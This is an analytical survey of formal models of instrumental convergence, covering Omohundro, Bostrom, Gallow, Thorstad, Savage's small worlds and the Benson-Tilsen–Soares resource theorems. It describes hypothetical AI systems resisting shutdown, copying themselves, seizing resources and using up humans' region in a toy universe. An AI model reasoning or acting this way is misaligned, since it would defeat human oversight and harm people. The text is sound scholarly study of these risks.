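# Formal proofs of instrumental convergence: small-world models and whether their results hold in realistic decisions

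## What the formal studies try to prove

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means. An agent values a final goal for its own sake, and a means because it helps achieve a final goal. Money is a familiar example of a means, since most people work for it but want it for quite different reasons. The claim matters in artificial intelligence (AI) because the builders of a very capable system may not know its final goal. If almost any goal would give such a system reason to keep running, protect its goals from change and gather resources, people could predict some of its behavior, and some of the danger, without knowing the goal.

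The case for instrumental convergence at first relied on examples and plausible reasoning. Since 2015, several researchers have proved versions of it as theorems in simplified models of choice. Philosophers disagree about how much we can learn from these theorems about agents in the real world.

### Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's definition

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. His example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It can't play chess while it is off, so judged by that goal, almost any action that keeps it running is better than one that lets somebody unplug it. In a short presentation of the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he added that the robot would try to copy itself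 onto other machines and to steal resources. He said that space, time, free energy and matter help with "almost all goals", and that nothing in the goal of playing chess makes the robot care whom it hurts in getting them. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) condenses the shutdown argument to one sentence, which Omohundro reported his nine-year-old nephew could follow and explain to friends.

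Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) named instrumental convergence and gave it a definition that later authors still quote. The paper pairs it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent machine might, for example, want only to calculate the decimals of pi. Bostrom argued that some of such a machine's behavior is still predictable because some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that across many different final goals and circumstances, "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized". He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values, and he listed five: self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. The pi-calculating machine would therefore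 have reason, in many situations, to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate threats to itself. Bostrom noted that humans might be such threats and that they are made of physical resources.

He hedged this more than summaries of his view usually suggest. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence of its own. New technology takes resources to obtain and effort to learn. Agents that can't gather resources easily may gain too little from having more to justify the effort. He argued most strongly about a superintelligence without serious rivals, which could use self-copying space probes to gather more resources with very little effort. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could then keep acquiring resources to recount them, provided it could do so without giving up anything it cared about.

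### Useful to have, rational to pursue, pursued to catastrophe

In his definition of instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers what agents will probably do from what would help them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that this inference is a bad one. He writes that being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it, and he might fail anyway. Whether it is rational to pursue a means depends on what the pursuit requires, what could go wrong, and what else the agent could be doing. Suppose an AI system's only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible. It could find some use for better technology and more resources, but stopping to acquire them would delay the milk.

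Gallow thinks people often blur this distinction when they say that an AI system "will be incentivised" to get power. They may mean that power would be useful to the system if it had it, which is easy to show, or that seeking power is rational for it, which is much harder to show. Even the easy claim is empty if "power" just means the ability to achieve one's ends without cost, because power is then valuable to everyone in the same way that costless birthday candles are.

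Defenders of convergence have answered that a superintelligence could acquire resources and technology so easily that the drawbacks would hardly matter. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small is already assuming something about the agent's goals, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to rule out. This reply is stronger for drawbacks such as harming people or being interrupted, because how much an agent minds them depends on what it wants. It is weaker for the risk that a plan fails, which depends partly on skill, because a more capable agent will fail less often whatever its goals are.

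In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, across a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would probably pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad points out that several recent authors define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone, although an argument for catastrophe depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the strongest of the three.

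His example is a bank robbery. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent usually has several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one of them. This offers a sceptic about AI safety only limited comfort, since the scruples in the example are human ones and the orthogonality thesis gives no assurance that a machine will have any. But the example does show that predicting catastrophe requires some account of what else the machine values and how strongly, in addition to a list of things it would find useful.

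Gallow and Thorstad draw slightly different distinctions. Gallow asks what it would be rational for an agent to pursue, while Thorstad asks what agents would be likely to pursue. The answers are the same for a perfectly rational agent, but they could differ for a trained system, which may plan badly or follow habits.

### What "promoting" a goal means

Even the weakest of these claims leaves the word "promotes" unexplained. Philosophers generally hold that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something when doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what "promotes" means here. Putting up an umbrella promotes the goal of staying dry, unless the umbrella is full of holes. The obvious account is that an act promotes a goal when it makes achieving the goal more probable, but this account is incomplete without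 a baseline for comparison.

One candidate for the baseline is the probability of success if the agent does nothing. Sharadin imagines a job applicant, Artie, who will get the job if he leaves the hiring committee alone and lose it if he does anything else. Doing nothing plainly promotes his goal, but this account implies that it doesn't, because doing nothing cannot make success more probable than the baseline. Another candidate is the probability of success if the agent does not perform the act in question. Now suppose that Artie will get the job if he writes to the head of department, and that if he did not, he would write to the dean, who would also give him the job. Writing to the head guarantees success but does not make it more probable than it would otherwise have been, so on this account it does not promote his goal either.

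Sharadin's remedy is to treat promotion as a comparison between acts. Doing one thing *rather than another* promotes a goal when the goal is more probable given the first act than given the second. The claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal is therefore incomplete until the alternative is specified. Acquiring resources may promote a great many goals compared with sitting idle, but it does not promote the goal of fetching milk quickly compared with going straight to the shop. Sharadin concludes that neither probabilistic accounts of promotion nor their main rivals support the alarming conclusion, and suspects that any convergent reasons would be very weak. The argument does not show that agents will not seek resources, since the relevant alternatives in a particular decision might all be worse, but it does show that the question can't be settled without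 specifying those alternatives.

### Why a proof needs a model

Thorstad says researchers turned to mathematics because the informal arguments had failed to persuade sceptics. To prove anything about "a wide range of final goals", they first had to specify what a goal is, what the agent can do, and how to count goals. A model supplies these specifications and has three main parts.

It starts with a list of outcomes. A final goal is then a function that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. Next comes a set of acts, together with the probability of each outcome given each act. The expected utility of an act is the average of the numbers, weighted by those probabilities. In symbols, where D(W) is the number that the goal gives to outcome W, and P_A(W) is the probability of W supposing that the agent does A:

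EU(A) = Σ D(W) × P_A(W), summed over all outcomes W.

In these models, a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. The model lists the acts, and the agent compares each one with the others, which also settles Sharadin's question.

A shop robot at closing time can switch itself off, or it can stay on and then choose between cleaning the floor and stocking the shelves. The jobs sometimes fail.

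| Plan | Floor clean | Shelves full | Nothing done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on and clean | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Stay on and stock | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the robot's goal assigns a utility of 10 to a clean floor, 2 to full shelves and 0 to nothing done, then cleaning has an expected utility of 9, stocking 1.2 and switching off 0. If the goal instead assigns 0 to a clean floor, 10 to full shelves and 4 to nothing done, then stocking has an expected utility of 7.6, switching off 4 and cleaning 0.4. The robot stays on under both goals. It would switch off if its goal assigned the highest utility to nothing done.

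The remaining ingredient is a probability distribution over goals, which gives "most" a precise meaning. The studies usually draw goals at random to represent ignorance about what the agent wants. Gallow sets three conditions on the draw. Every outcome has the same average value, so there is no reason to expect the agent to prefer one outcome to another. Values are spread symmetrically around that average. Learning how much the agent values some outcomes gives no information about how much it values the rest. He grants for the sake of argument that an AI system's goals are like random draws unless somebody designs them carefully, but notes the fair objection that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task.

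For some of his results, Gallow adds the stronger assumption that the robot's three numbers are drawn independently from the same bell curve. Cleaning beats switching off exactly when the robot values a clean floor above nothing done, because the one-in-ten chance of failure shrinks the gap between them but cannot reverse it. The same is true of stocking. Switching off is therefore the best plan only when "nothing done" has the highest of the three numbers, which happens one time in three, so staying on is rational for two thirds of the goals. Gallow counts an act as convergent, in a deliberately weak sense, if its chance of being chosen from a menu of *n* acts is better than 1/*n*. The robot's opening choice has two options, on and off, so staying on is convergent because two thirds is more than one half.

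This small proof of instrumental convergence establishes little. The robot leaves its own switch alone, but the model includes no owner trying to unplug it and no action that would stop her, so the proof doesn't show whether the robot would resist or cause a catastrophe. The fraction also depends on the list, because adding a third job with its own outcome would raise it from two thirds to three quarters.

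The calculation also assumes that the robot maximises expected utility. Omohundro defends this assumption by arguing that agents that fail to do so waste resources by their own standards. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, will drive in circles and never be better off. A system able to rewrite itself would have reason to remove such inconsistencies. Bostrom was less sure, observing that an agent loses little by keeping some of them if it does not expect anyone to exploit them.

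The robot also has only one number for "nothing done", so it rates trying and failing the same as spending the night switched off. If those outcomes had separate numbers, preferring a clean floor to nothing done would no longer imply preferring cleaning to switching off. Gallow calls a decision "small-world" when, as here, the same outcome could come from more than one act, and he argues that real agents do not face such decisions. The published theorems are far more general than this example and hold in their own models, so the remaining question is which features of a real decision would break them.

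## Small worlds and grand worlds

Gallow takes the terms "small world" and "grand world" from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book gave expected utility theory one of its standard foundations. Savage asked how a person can think sensibly about one decision without thinking about the rest of their life at the same time, while Gallow asks whether a simplified decision leaves out something an agent might care about. The problems overlap, but the same decision can be small in Savage's sense and grand in Gallow's.

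### Savage's omelet

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) describes a person's decision in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state describes every relevant aspect of what the person is uncertain about. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act assigns a consequence to each state. In his example, someone making an omelet has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth, unbroken egg that may be rotten.

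| Act | If the sixth egg is good | If the sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

Savage compares a world consisting of one brown egg with a world consisting of the dozen it came from. "The brown egg is rotten" completely describes one state of the one-egg world. In the world of the dozen, the same sentence covers 2,048 states, one for each combination of good and rotten among the other eleven eggs. A smaller world comes from ignoring some distinctions between states, without ruling any states out.

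Savage thought that, in principle, using the larger of two worlds does no harm. This suggests always using the largest one, the entire history of the universe, but he doubted anybody could describe such a world precisely enough. He also treated a chain of decisions as a single choice of plan, on the principle of "Look before you leap". Taken to its limit, this principle would require a person to choose today a single policy for the rest of their life, with instructions for every contingency. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous", because the task is far beyond people, who can't plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way.

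People therefore confine their attention to a problem small enough to plan fully before acting, and leave other decisions until they arise. Savage said he could not give rules for choosing a small world and suspected that the choice was a matter of judgment and experience.

### Jones's car and the test of a faithful small world

Ignoring distinctions between states also changes what counts as a consequence. In another of Savage's examples, Jones can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan, spend it on a convertible, or keep the money. The simplest analysis treats each of these as a sure consequence. But buying the convertible is really an act with uncertain results, because the car's value depends on things Jones does not know, such as whether he will arrange a long vacation somewhere warm or whether an illness in the family will leave him short of money.

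In Savage's definition, a small world groups the states of the grand world and treats each group as a single state. It also treats some grand-world acts as consequences. He added that a cash prize is, strictly, an opportunity to choose among many purchases, and he proposed representing the prize by the best choice it makes available.

He then asked when a small world is faithful to the grand one. He called it a "microcosm" if it satisfies his seven postulates for rational preference and also gives every event the same probability, and every consequence the same utility, as the grand world does. To his surprise, the utilities come out right whenever the postulates hold, but the probabilities may not. They agree with the grand world only if the advantage of one consequence over another does not depend on which small-world event occurs. If f and g are any two of the small-world consequences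 and B is any small-world event with a positive probability, the condition is:

E(f − g, given B) = E(f − g).

Here E is the expected value in the grand world. Savage illustrated a failure of the condition with a mathematical construction on a square, but Jones's convertible is a simpler example. Suppose Jones thinks a dry summer and a wet summer are equally likely. Compared with having no car, the convertible is worth 3 to him in a dry summer and 1 in a wet one, so it is worth 2 on average. He can choose one of two free bets. The first pays out the convertible if the summer is dry, and the second if it is wet. An analyst who treats the convertible as a prize worth 2, and gives each summer a probability of one half, will value both bets at 1, but Jones values the first at 1.5 and the second at 0.5.

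The small world can still represent Jones's preference, but only by giving the dry summer a probability of three quarters, which he does not believe. Savage used the term "pseudo-microcosm" for a small world that satisfies the postulates but may have the wrong probabilities. The person's choices in it look consistent, so an observer could not detect the mistake from them.

A lottery avoids the problem because the number on the winning ticket doesn't affect how useful a car is, so Jones's prizes keep the same relative value whichever number comes up. Savage thought the danger of mistaking a pseudo-microcosm for a real microcosm was remote, but he admitted he had no practical test for one. Checking the condition directly requires knowing what the prizes are worth in the grand world, which small worlds were supposed to make unnecessary.

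Shafer was more sceptical in *Savage Revisited* (1986). He argued that people construct small worlds as frameworks for judging probability and value. He treated an expected utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares a real decision with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance, and the analogy may be good or bad. On this view, we may learn little from a correct theorem about a small world if the decision we face does not resemble the gambler's.

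### Gallow's definition and the case of the uncertain act

Gallow says that he is "slightly abusing" Savage's terminology. He uses "world" to mean a complete outcome as the model describes it. A decision is small-world if at least one outcome could come from more than one act, as in the shop robot's decision. It is grand-world if the description of every outcome identifies the act that led to it.

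He uses a case called Certain and Uncertain Acts to show how the difference can matter. Sia, his name for a superintelligent agent whose goals nobody knows, faces a list of possible outcomes. For each outcome she has a "certain" act, which she knows would bring it about. She also has one "uncertain" act, which might bring about any outcome on the list.

Suppose there are three outcomes, which Sia values at 10, 4 and 1, and the uncertain act gives each of them a probability of one third. The uncertain act has an expected utility of 5, while the certain act that leads to the best outcome gives her 10. Whatever her goal, the uncertain act can't have a higher expected utility than the best certain act, because an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. The two tie only if Sia values every outcome equally.

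The proof shows convergence only because the outcomes do not record how they came about. Under that restriction, no goal makes the uncertain act better than all the alternatives, so we know something about Sia's behavior without knowing what she wants. But Gallow points out that Sia might prefer not to know what the future will bring. Her goal could then assign a higher number to an outcome that came as a surprise than to the same outcome chosen knowingly. If a surprise is worth an extra 6 to her, the three outcomes of the uncertain act are worth 16, 10 and 7. Their average is 11, which is higher than the value of the best certain act.

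The more detailed description shows that the simpler one had excluded every goal that would lead Sia to choose the uncertain act, but not that she will choose it. Gallow then proves that every available act in a grand-world decision is the best one for some goals.

Gallow thinks grand-world decisions are the right ones to consider because "the real world is a grand world". Suppose Sia most wants to calculate the digits of pi, and can continue or take a break to turn humanity's atoms into something more useful. Anyone estimating how likely she is to disempower humanity should not start by assuming that she doesn't mind the break. Gallow notes that many formal studies of instrumental convergence start by assuming a small-world decision.

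Savage's practical objection to grand worlds has little force here. Savage was thinking of a person who would have to consider the whole future in detail, but Gallow's definition requires far less. A modeller can turn any small-world decision into a grand-world one by adding the name of the chosen act to each outcome, and an agent can know what it has chosen without superhuman foresight.

A better objection is that adding the name of the act to the description of an outcome allows strange goals, such as preferring to press a left-hand button over a right-hand one for no further reason. One could reasonably think that such goals are unlikely in a real AI system and that a model is better without them. But a description that omits the act and everything that distinguishes its results also rules out ordinary preferences about how an outcome comes about. People mind delays, broken promises and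 harm done along the way, and designers may want their systems to have the same preferences.

### What "small" does not mean

Savage's omelet is a grand-world decision in Gallow's sense. None of the six consequences in its table appears in more than one row, because Savage included the washing-up and the wasted eggs. If he had recorded only the size of the omelet, breaking the egg into the bowl and breaking it into the saucer could both have led to "six-egg omelet", and the decision would have been small-world in that sense. By Savage's standard, the decision is small-world either way, since the table leaves out nearly everything else in the cook's life.

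Savage's definitions also allow two acts to lead to the same consequence in the grand world. If Sia cares only about the number of digits she computes, a description of her decision could include everything she values and still have outcomes that several acts might produce.

A small world in either sense can have many states. *A Note on States and Acts* considers a list of states in which each state specifies the consequence of every available action. With two actions, owning a firm or not owning it, and two consequences, $100 or nothing, there are four states. With ten actions and ten consequences, there are ten billion. The paper points out that such a list, although typically large, is still a small world in Savage's sense because it covers only the actions and consequences relevant to one decision. Certain and Uncertain Acts would still be a small-world decision in Gallow's sense if it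 had a million outcomes.

Other writers use "large world" for a decision in which the agent can't think through all the possibilities in advance. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines the contrast using two proverbs that Savage used. A world is small if you can always look before you leap, and large if there are some bridges you can't cross until you come to them. The paper argues that Bayesian decision theory, in which an agent assigns probabilities to all the possibilities and maximises expected utility, is valid only in small worlds.

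Gallow's grand worlds are small by this definition, because he assumes finitely many possible outcomes and assumes that Sia can assign each one a probability given each of her acts. He criticizes the earlier models for combining possibilities that an agent might value differently. Possibilities that nobody has thought of are a separate problem, which would affect his own theorems as much as the ones he criticizes.

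### When a coarse description gives the right advice

Combining possibilities is often harmless. An agent choosing between two routes to the shop can usually ignore the color of the cars it will pass. We can use the definition of expected utility to say when such an omission is safe, at least for a single agent whose goal is known.

Start with a full list of outcomes, W, and sort them into lumps, L. One lump might contain every outcome in which the project succeeds, and another every outcome in which it fails. For each act A, the total expected utility is the same whether we add up the outcomes one at a time or go lump by lump:

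EU(A) = Σ P_A(L) × V_A(L), summed over all lumps L.

P_A(L) is the probability that the outcome falls in the lump if the agent does A. V_A(L) is the average value of the outcomes in the lump, weighted by how likely each of them is given that the agent does A and the outcome falls in that lump:

V_A(L) = Σ D(W) × P_A(W) / P_A(L), summed over the outcomes W in L.

A coarse description keeps the probabilities but gives each lump a single utility, which is used for every act. If the average utility within each lump is the same whichever act the agent chooses, using that average gives exactly the right expected utilities. If the average depends on the act, no single number is right for all of them, and the coarse calculation may rank the acts wrongly.

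Suppose an agent is working on a project and values success at 10 and failure at 0. If it carries on, it has a 0.8 chance of success. If it stops to gather resources first, its chance rises to 0.9. On this coarse description, gathering resources is the better plan. Now suppose the agent also assigns a value of -2 to being interrupted, whether or not the project succeeds.

| Description | Act | Value of success | Value of failure | Expected utility |
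|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure only | Gather resources | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Success or failure only | Carry on | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Interruption included | Gather resources | 8 | −2 | 7 |
| Interruption included | Carry on | 10 | 0 | 8 |

The ranking reverses. The resources still raise the chance of success by a tenth, but that increase is worth only 1 to the agent, and getting it would mean a loss of 2.

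The extra detail need not count against gathering resources. An agent that enjoyed gathering them as much as the other agent hates interruptions would rate that plan at 11 instead of 9. The size of the advantage also matters. If carrying on had only a 0.01 chance of success, its expected utility would be 0.1, and the agent that hates interruptions would still gather resources, for an expected utility of 7. More generally, if the number given to each lump is never wrong by more than d for any act, then no act's expected utility is wrong by more than d, and the coarse description correctly ranks any two acts it puts more than 2d apart. Defenders of the simplified models can therefore appeal to cases in which resources make an enormous difference to success, but they still have to argue that it is enormous compared with everything the model leaves out. Whether it is depends on the agent's goal.

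There are two simple ways to meet the condition. The agent may value all the outcomes in a lump equally, in which case their average value can't change. Or it may value them differently, but its choice of act doesn't affect their relative probabilities. The weather might be an example of the second. Suppose the chance of rain is 50%, and success is worth 11 on a dry day and 9 on a rainy one. If each plan is as likely to succeed in rain as in dry weather, success is worth 10 on average under both plans, and the agent can leave the weather out.

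The coarse calculation can be inexact even when the agent has no influence over the weather. Suppose carrying on always succeeds on dry days and succeeds 60 percent of the time on rainy ones. It still succeeds 80 percent of the time overall, but more of its successes now come on dry days, so their average value rises to 10.25. The expected utility of carrying on becomes 8.2 instead of 8. Gathering resources is still the better plan, with an expected utility of 9, because the error is smaller than the gap between the plans.

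Savage's condition for a microcosm is slightly more permissive, because it concerns only differences between prizes. He could allow a dry summer to be better in itself than a wet one. The acts in his theory do not change the weather, so a dry summer's own value adds the same amount to the value of every bet and does not change how the bets rank.

When the condition fails, the modeller can usually fix the model by adding a few outcomes, without describing a full history of the universe. The agent that hates interruptions needs four outcomes instead of two, because success and failure can each happen with or without an interruption. But the modeller has to know what the agent cares about to choose the right outcomes, and the agent may not have decided that itself. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) extends the framework of rational choice to agents that refine their values as well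 as their beliefs. Claims about most goals don't specify a particular goal, so checking the condition for one agent does not settle them.

### Agents that give extra weight to risk

The argument about lumps depends on averaging, and some theories of rational choice do not simply average. The best known in this debate is risk-weighted expected utility theory, which Lara Buchak defends. It allows a rational agent to care about how an act spreads its risks as well as its average result. In this theory, the weight of an outcome depends on both its own probability and the probability of getting something strictly better (Easwaran 2026, *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*).

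Briggs's lecture slides *Risk* compare the formulas for ordinary and risk-weighted expected utility. Both can start from the worst outcome and add up the improvements. Ordinary expected utility multiplies each improvement by the probability of getting at least that much. The risk-weighted version first applies a function r to that probability. In Briggs's example, r squares the probability, so an improvement with a one-half chance is multiplied by one quarter instead of one half.

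With this function, the coarse description can fail even when the condition on lumps holds. Suppose an agent can choose between a guaranteed 5 and a gamble that pays 10 half the time and otherwise leads to a fair coin toss for 10 or nothing. The toss is the same however the agent comes to face it, so an expected utility maximiser can replace the toss with its average value of 5 and still value the gamble at 7.5.

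For the risk-weighted agent, the toss on its own is worth 2.5, a quarter of 10. If the agent enters 2.5 as the value of the toss, the gamble guarantees at least 2.5 and offers a one-half chance of 7.5 more. The gamble is then worth 2.5 plus a quarter of 7.5, or 4.375, so the agent prefers the guaranteed 5. If the agent describes the gamble in full, the gamble offers a three-quarters chance of 10. The square of three quarters is nine sixteenths, so the gamble is worth 5.625 and the agent prefers it to the guaranteed 5. The agent's choice therefore depends on whether it treats the coin toss as one outcome or two.

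Thoma and Weisberg (2017) use this sensitivity to description against the theory in *Risk writ large*. Its supporters motivate it with small-world problems such as the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which many people's preferences violate expected utility theory. Thoma and Weisberg argue that the theory is by nature a grand-world theory. They found that, when the Allais lotteries are described in one natural way in a grand-world setting, the version of the theory Buchak had presented makes the agent risk-seeking instead of risk-averse. Buchak (2017) responded to them in *Replies to Commentators*. Briggs has separately objected that agents who follow the theory lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions. Buchak accepts that this objection reveals some drawbacks of her view, but denies that it gives a reason to call such agents irrational.

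Briggs (2020), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, raises a further problem for risk-weighted agents. The principle is, roughly, that someone who would prefer one act to another whether or not an event happened should also prefer it when they don't know whether the event happened. Risk-weighted agents can violate this principle, and Briggs shows that in a sequence of choices this can lead them to a strategy that does worse than some available alternative in every possible state of the world. Someone who thinks no ideally rational agent would do this can set the exception aside when reasoning about ideal agents. But a real system might still weigh risk this way, and a small-world model that was accurate for an expected utility maximiser could then predict the wrong choice.

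## A proof from resources: the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares

One of the earliest attempts to turn Omohundro's argument into theorems was a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies long-term risks from AI. Its lead author, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, was a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Nate Soares, who wrote it with him, was MIRI's executive director. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), described it as a paper on strategies that tend to be useful for most possible ends. Thorstad notes that most later theorems build on a different model, by Alexander Turner and colleagues.

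In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares modeled an agent that can trade, gather resources or leave part of the universe alone, and asked when it would do each. They were responding to people who expected a powerful AI system to leave humanity in peace. Frank Tipler had argued that resources are so abundant that such a system would not need ours. Mark Waser had argued that cooperation and trade are useful for most goals, so intelligent systems would have to become ethical. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expected their theorems to look trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious.

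### Regions, resources and a final state

The model divides the universe into a finite number of regions. At each time step, every region is in one of finitely many states, and the agent chooses an action for each region. A region's next state depends only on its present state and the action the agent takes there.

The agent also holds a pool of resources. At each step it can allocate some of them to regions and keep the rest, but it can't allocate the same resource to two regions at once. The actions available in a region depend on what the agent has allocated to it. An action may use those resources up, return them or produce new ones. The next pool is what the agent kept plus what its actions return or produce.

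"Resource" is meant very broadly here, so a machine that lets the agent turn ore into steel counts as one. The model can represent space travel by giving the agent only useless actions in a distant region until it has acquired and spent the resources needed to get there. Regions affect one another only through the pool of resources.

The agent's final goal gives a number to each state of each region, and the utility of the whole universe is the sum of those numbers:

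U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

A strategy specifies the agent's actions and allocations at every step until it halts. A strategy is feasible if the agent always has the resources it requires. The value of a history is the value of its final state, and the agent picks a feasible strategy that leads to the most valuable final state. The model has no chance events, so the agent knows where each strategy leads, and nothing it attempts can fail.

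### Null actions and cheap lunches

Suppose an agent runs a factory next to a meadow. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action in the meadow *null* if it returns no more resources than the agent put in. Burning fuel to mow the grass is a null action. The agent is *indifferent* to the meadow if its goal assigns the same value to every state of the meadow. Such an agent acts in the meadow only for the sake of the factory.

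A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region in which every action returns all the resources the agent allocated to it, and at least one action also yields something new. Drilling in the meadow is a cheap lunch if the drill strikes oil and comes back undamaged. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that requires no resources, such as picking up firewood by hand. A cheap lunch is *compatible* with the agent's plan for the other regions if it uses only resources that plan leaves idle. If the factory needs the drill all day, drilling in the meadow is not compatible with running the factory.

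Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the idea with solar panels, which take energy to build and later generate that much energy in return. But their formal definition requires the resources to come back at every time step, so panels qualify only if a single step is long enough for them to generate the energy used to build them.

### The three theorems

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that is indifferent to the meadow. If a cheap lunch in the meadow is compatible with some optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action there.

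The proof starts with an optimal strategy. If that strategy already gets something new from the meadow, the result holds. Otherwise, the proof replaces its actions in the meadow with the cheap lunch. The old actions added nothing to the pool, and the lunch returns everything it borrows, so the factory can run as before and end in the same state. The meadow may end in a different state, but the agent doesn't care about the meadow, so the new strategy is just as good as the old one. A free lunch borrows nothing, so it is compatible with every strategy. When one is available, the result holds whatever the agent wants elsewhere.

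Theorem 1 establishes only a tie between drilling in the meadow and leaving it alone. If the factory has no use for oil, the agent has no reason to prefer either. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not specify how the agent chooses between equally good strategies, and the slightest dislike of drilling would make leaving the meadow alone the better choice.

In Theorem 2, the agent also has a use for the oil. Let *u* be the best result the agent can get outside the meadow without taking anything new from it. Suppose some plan for the factory would do better than *u*, and a compatible cheap lunch in the meadow would supply the extra resources the plan needs. Then *every* optimal strategy includes a non-null action in the meadow. A strategy that takes nothing new from the meadow gets at most *u* elsewhere, while drilling and using the oil gets more than *u*. The agent is indifferent to what happens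 in the meadow, so the meadow adds the same amount to both totals, and a strategy that takes nothing new from it can always be improved.

Theorem 3 extends this to agents that care about the meadow. The difference between the values an agent gives to the meadow's best and worst states measures how much the agent cares. If the resources from the meadow improve the result elsewhere by more than that difference, every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action in the meadow.

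Suppose the factory is worth 10 without the oil and 14 with it, and the meadow's worst state is worth 0. The relevant comparison is between the most the agent could get by taking nothing and the least it could get by drilling.

| Value of the meadow's best state | Most it can get by taking nothing | Least it can get by drilling | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 | It takes resources (Theorem 2) |
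| 3 | 13 | 14 | It takes resources (Theorem 3) |
| 5 | 15 | 14 | Neither theorem applies |

If the meadow's state can change the agent's utility by at most 3, the agent drills even if drilling ruins the meadow. If it can change the agent's utility by 5, whether the agent drills depends on details that the theorem does not use. Suppose the meadow is now in its best state. If drilling would leave it worthless, the agent gets 15 by leaving it alone and 14 by drilling, so it does not drill. If drilling would leave the meadow worth 2, the agent gets 16 by drilling, so it drills.

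The conclusion of all three theorems is weaker than it may sound, because a non-null action is any action that gets the agent something new. Picking up one stick of firewood counts, and so does a fair trade with the people who live in the region. None of the theorems implies that the agent takes everything or does any damage.

The definitions also exclude most of the drawbacks that can make it irrational to pursue something useful. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reason that resources can never be detrimental, because they only add to the agent's freedom of action. This is true in their model, where an agent can leave a resource idle without penalty. Gallow objects to treating a larger set of options as valuable in general, citing two drawbacks that the model omits. Deliberating over more options takes more effort, and an agent with more options than its neighbors may provoke resentment and competition.

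### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also describe a toy universe in which the agent does use up nearly everything. Each region of this "Bit Universe" contains *m* bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step, the agent can burn one 0 or 1 in each region, which yields a unit of energy and permanently turns that bit into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. The agent's utility is a weighted sum of the number of 1s in each region, where each region's weight is zero or more.

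A small case has two regions of three bits each. Humans live in region *h*, which starts as 1, 1, 0. Region *a* starts as 0, 0, 0 and has a weight of 1. The agent has no stored energy. If it never touches *h*, the best it can do in *a* is to burn one bit and use the energy to set another to 1. The third bit doesn't help, because burning it would leave no bit to spend the energy on.

| Weight of *h* | Best final state of *h* | Best final state of *a* | Utility | Utility if it never touches *h* |
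|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | X, X, X | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.25 | X, X, X | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1 | X, X, 1 | 7 | 5 |

With a weight of 0, the agent is indifferent to *h* and burns all of it to fill *a* with 1s. With a weight of 0.25, it cares about *h* but does the same, which is consistent with Theorem 3. The state of *h* can change the agent's utility by at most 0.75, while the energy from *h* raises the result in *a* from 1 to 3. With a weight of 2, the agent spares the 1s in *h* and burns bits in *a* for the energy to change the remaining 0.

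The indifferent case generalizes. Suppose the agent gives *h* no weight and every other region some weight, and that at least *m* bits outside *h* start as 0. Then every optimal strategy burns all the bits in *h*, or all but one. Suppose instead that a strategy ends with two unburned bits in *h*. If a bit elsewhere is still 0, the agent could have burned one of the two and used the energy to set that bit to 1. If no bit elsewhere is still 0, the agent must have burned at least one bit outside *h*, because *h* supplied at most *m* − 2 units of energy, too few to set all the zeros to 1. It could have spared that bit by burning one of the two in *h* instead and, if the spared bit was a 0, burned the other to set it to 1. Either way, the strategy was not optimal. The argument assumes that the agent starts with no stored energy.

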